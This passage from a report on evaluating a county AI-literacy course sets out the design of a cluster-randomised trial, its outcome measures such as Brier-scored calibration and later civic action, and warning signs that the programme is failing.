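Teaching the 700 people in the 35 clusters that take the course first would need only a little less than one educator's year. Dividing the work among four or more educators would still be wise, because a trial with one educator mostly tests that person. The other 35 clusters would take the course a year later. Testing all 1,400 people twice, at $30 per test including compensation for their time, would cost $84,000, which fits the assumed evaluation budget.

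A county of 100,000 adults may struggle to find 70 suitable groups, but several counties could run the trial together. NSF expects each hub to include data collection and evaluation in its state plan, and a hub is well placed to organise the trial. It needs to happen before every county has the course, because after that there would be no comparison group, as happened with Kenya's expansion.

### What to measure

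The evaluator should choose one main measure before the trial and publish the choice. If the course does nothing, the chance of a false improvement on at least one of four separate measures is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single measure. The other measures are still worth collecting.

Tested knowledge is the obvious main measure. BRAC's recall checks covered the same points with every mother, which encourages coaching. To reduce this, the evaluator could write 60 questions and give each resident ten at random. Some questions should test facts, such as which office takes complaints, and others should test whether residents can apply them to a system the course never mentioned. People who run the course shouldn't see the questions.

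**Stating both sides** is a test for disputed subjects such as loss of control. The interviewer asks the resident to explain in a minute or two why some experts are worried, and then why others aren't. The two researchers who check the county sheet then read a transcript, without knowing whether the resident took the course. A resident passes only if each researcher accepts the account of their own side. Scoring takes a lot of work, so the evaluator might do it for a random quarter of the sample.

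**Calibrated belief** means that people are as sure as they ought to be. If someone is 70% sure of each of ten answers, about seven should be right. The evaluator can ask for a percentage with every factual answer and calculate a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while one given with 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way.

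Evaluators can ask residents whether experts agree on the chance of losing control of AI, and whether anyone has a way to measure it. Residents can answer both questions correctly whether they are very worried or not worried at all. Evaluators can't score a resident's own estimate of the chance, because nobody knows the right answer.

**Civic action after six months** is the measure closest to the programme's purpose. Where possible, and with residents' permission, the evaluator should use records such as questions to the county board, complaints and consultation responses. Sending both groups the same notice of a real consultation helps give everyone the same chance to respond. Comments for and against a system count equally.

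This measure will often fail to detect a change, because few people do such things. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% would take 58 clusters in each group on the same assumptions. A county with 35 should report the numbers and say that they are inconclusive.

The evaluator should also record what happens at each step between the training and the result. In *Why Programs Fail*, Schaffner, Glewwe and Sharma (2025) studied a government course for secondary teachers in Nepal that had little or no effect on what pupils learned. They found problems with uptake of the training and with how trainers ran the sessions. Some teachers did not know their subject well enough or did not use the new methods, and pupils had not mastered material from earlier grades. Each of these weaknesses explained part of the failure. A county that only tested residents at the end would know that its course had failed, but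 not whether to change the lessons, the educators or the time of day it was held.

### Signs that the programme is failing

Some of these would appear in the trial, and others in the programme's ordinary records.

- Confidence rises without knowledge. Suppose residents get 60% of answers right both before and after the course, but their average confidence goes from 60% to 80%. If they are equally confident of every answer, their Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28. The course has made them easier to fool.
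- Beliefs move only towards the messenger's view. Before the trial, each educator should write down privately how worried they are about advanced AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. A lottery then decides who teaches which cluster. If the classes of worried educators end up more worried and the classes of relaxed educators less so, the course is passing on opinions. With only a few educators, the trial would detect this only if the effect were large. A change in belief isn't a bad sign in itself, since someone who has just learned how easily criminals clone voices ought to worry more about phone calls.
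- Scores rise on questions that the lessons covered but not on new ones, which suggests that educators are teaching the test.
- Residents do well a week after the course and no better than the comparison group after six months. The county should then try shorter courses with more refreshers before it gives up.
- The number of sessions grows each year, but the same people keep coming. Attendance records can show this if they count different people as well as chairs filled.
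- Few people notice when the programme stops. If an educator is ill for a month and nobody rings to ask where the sessions have gone, the county has learned something that its activity reports won't tell it.

Before the trial, the county should decide how it will respond to each possible result, and publish that too. For example, it could hire more educators if the main measure improves by at least ten points, revise the course and test it again if the gain is smaller, and stop if a second trial finds no improvement. Without such a rule, people whose jobs depend on the programme could defend it by picking out one encouraging number.
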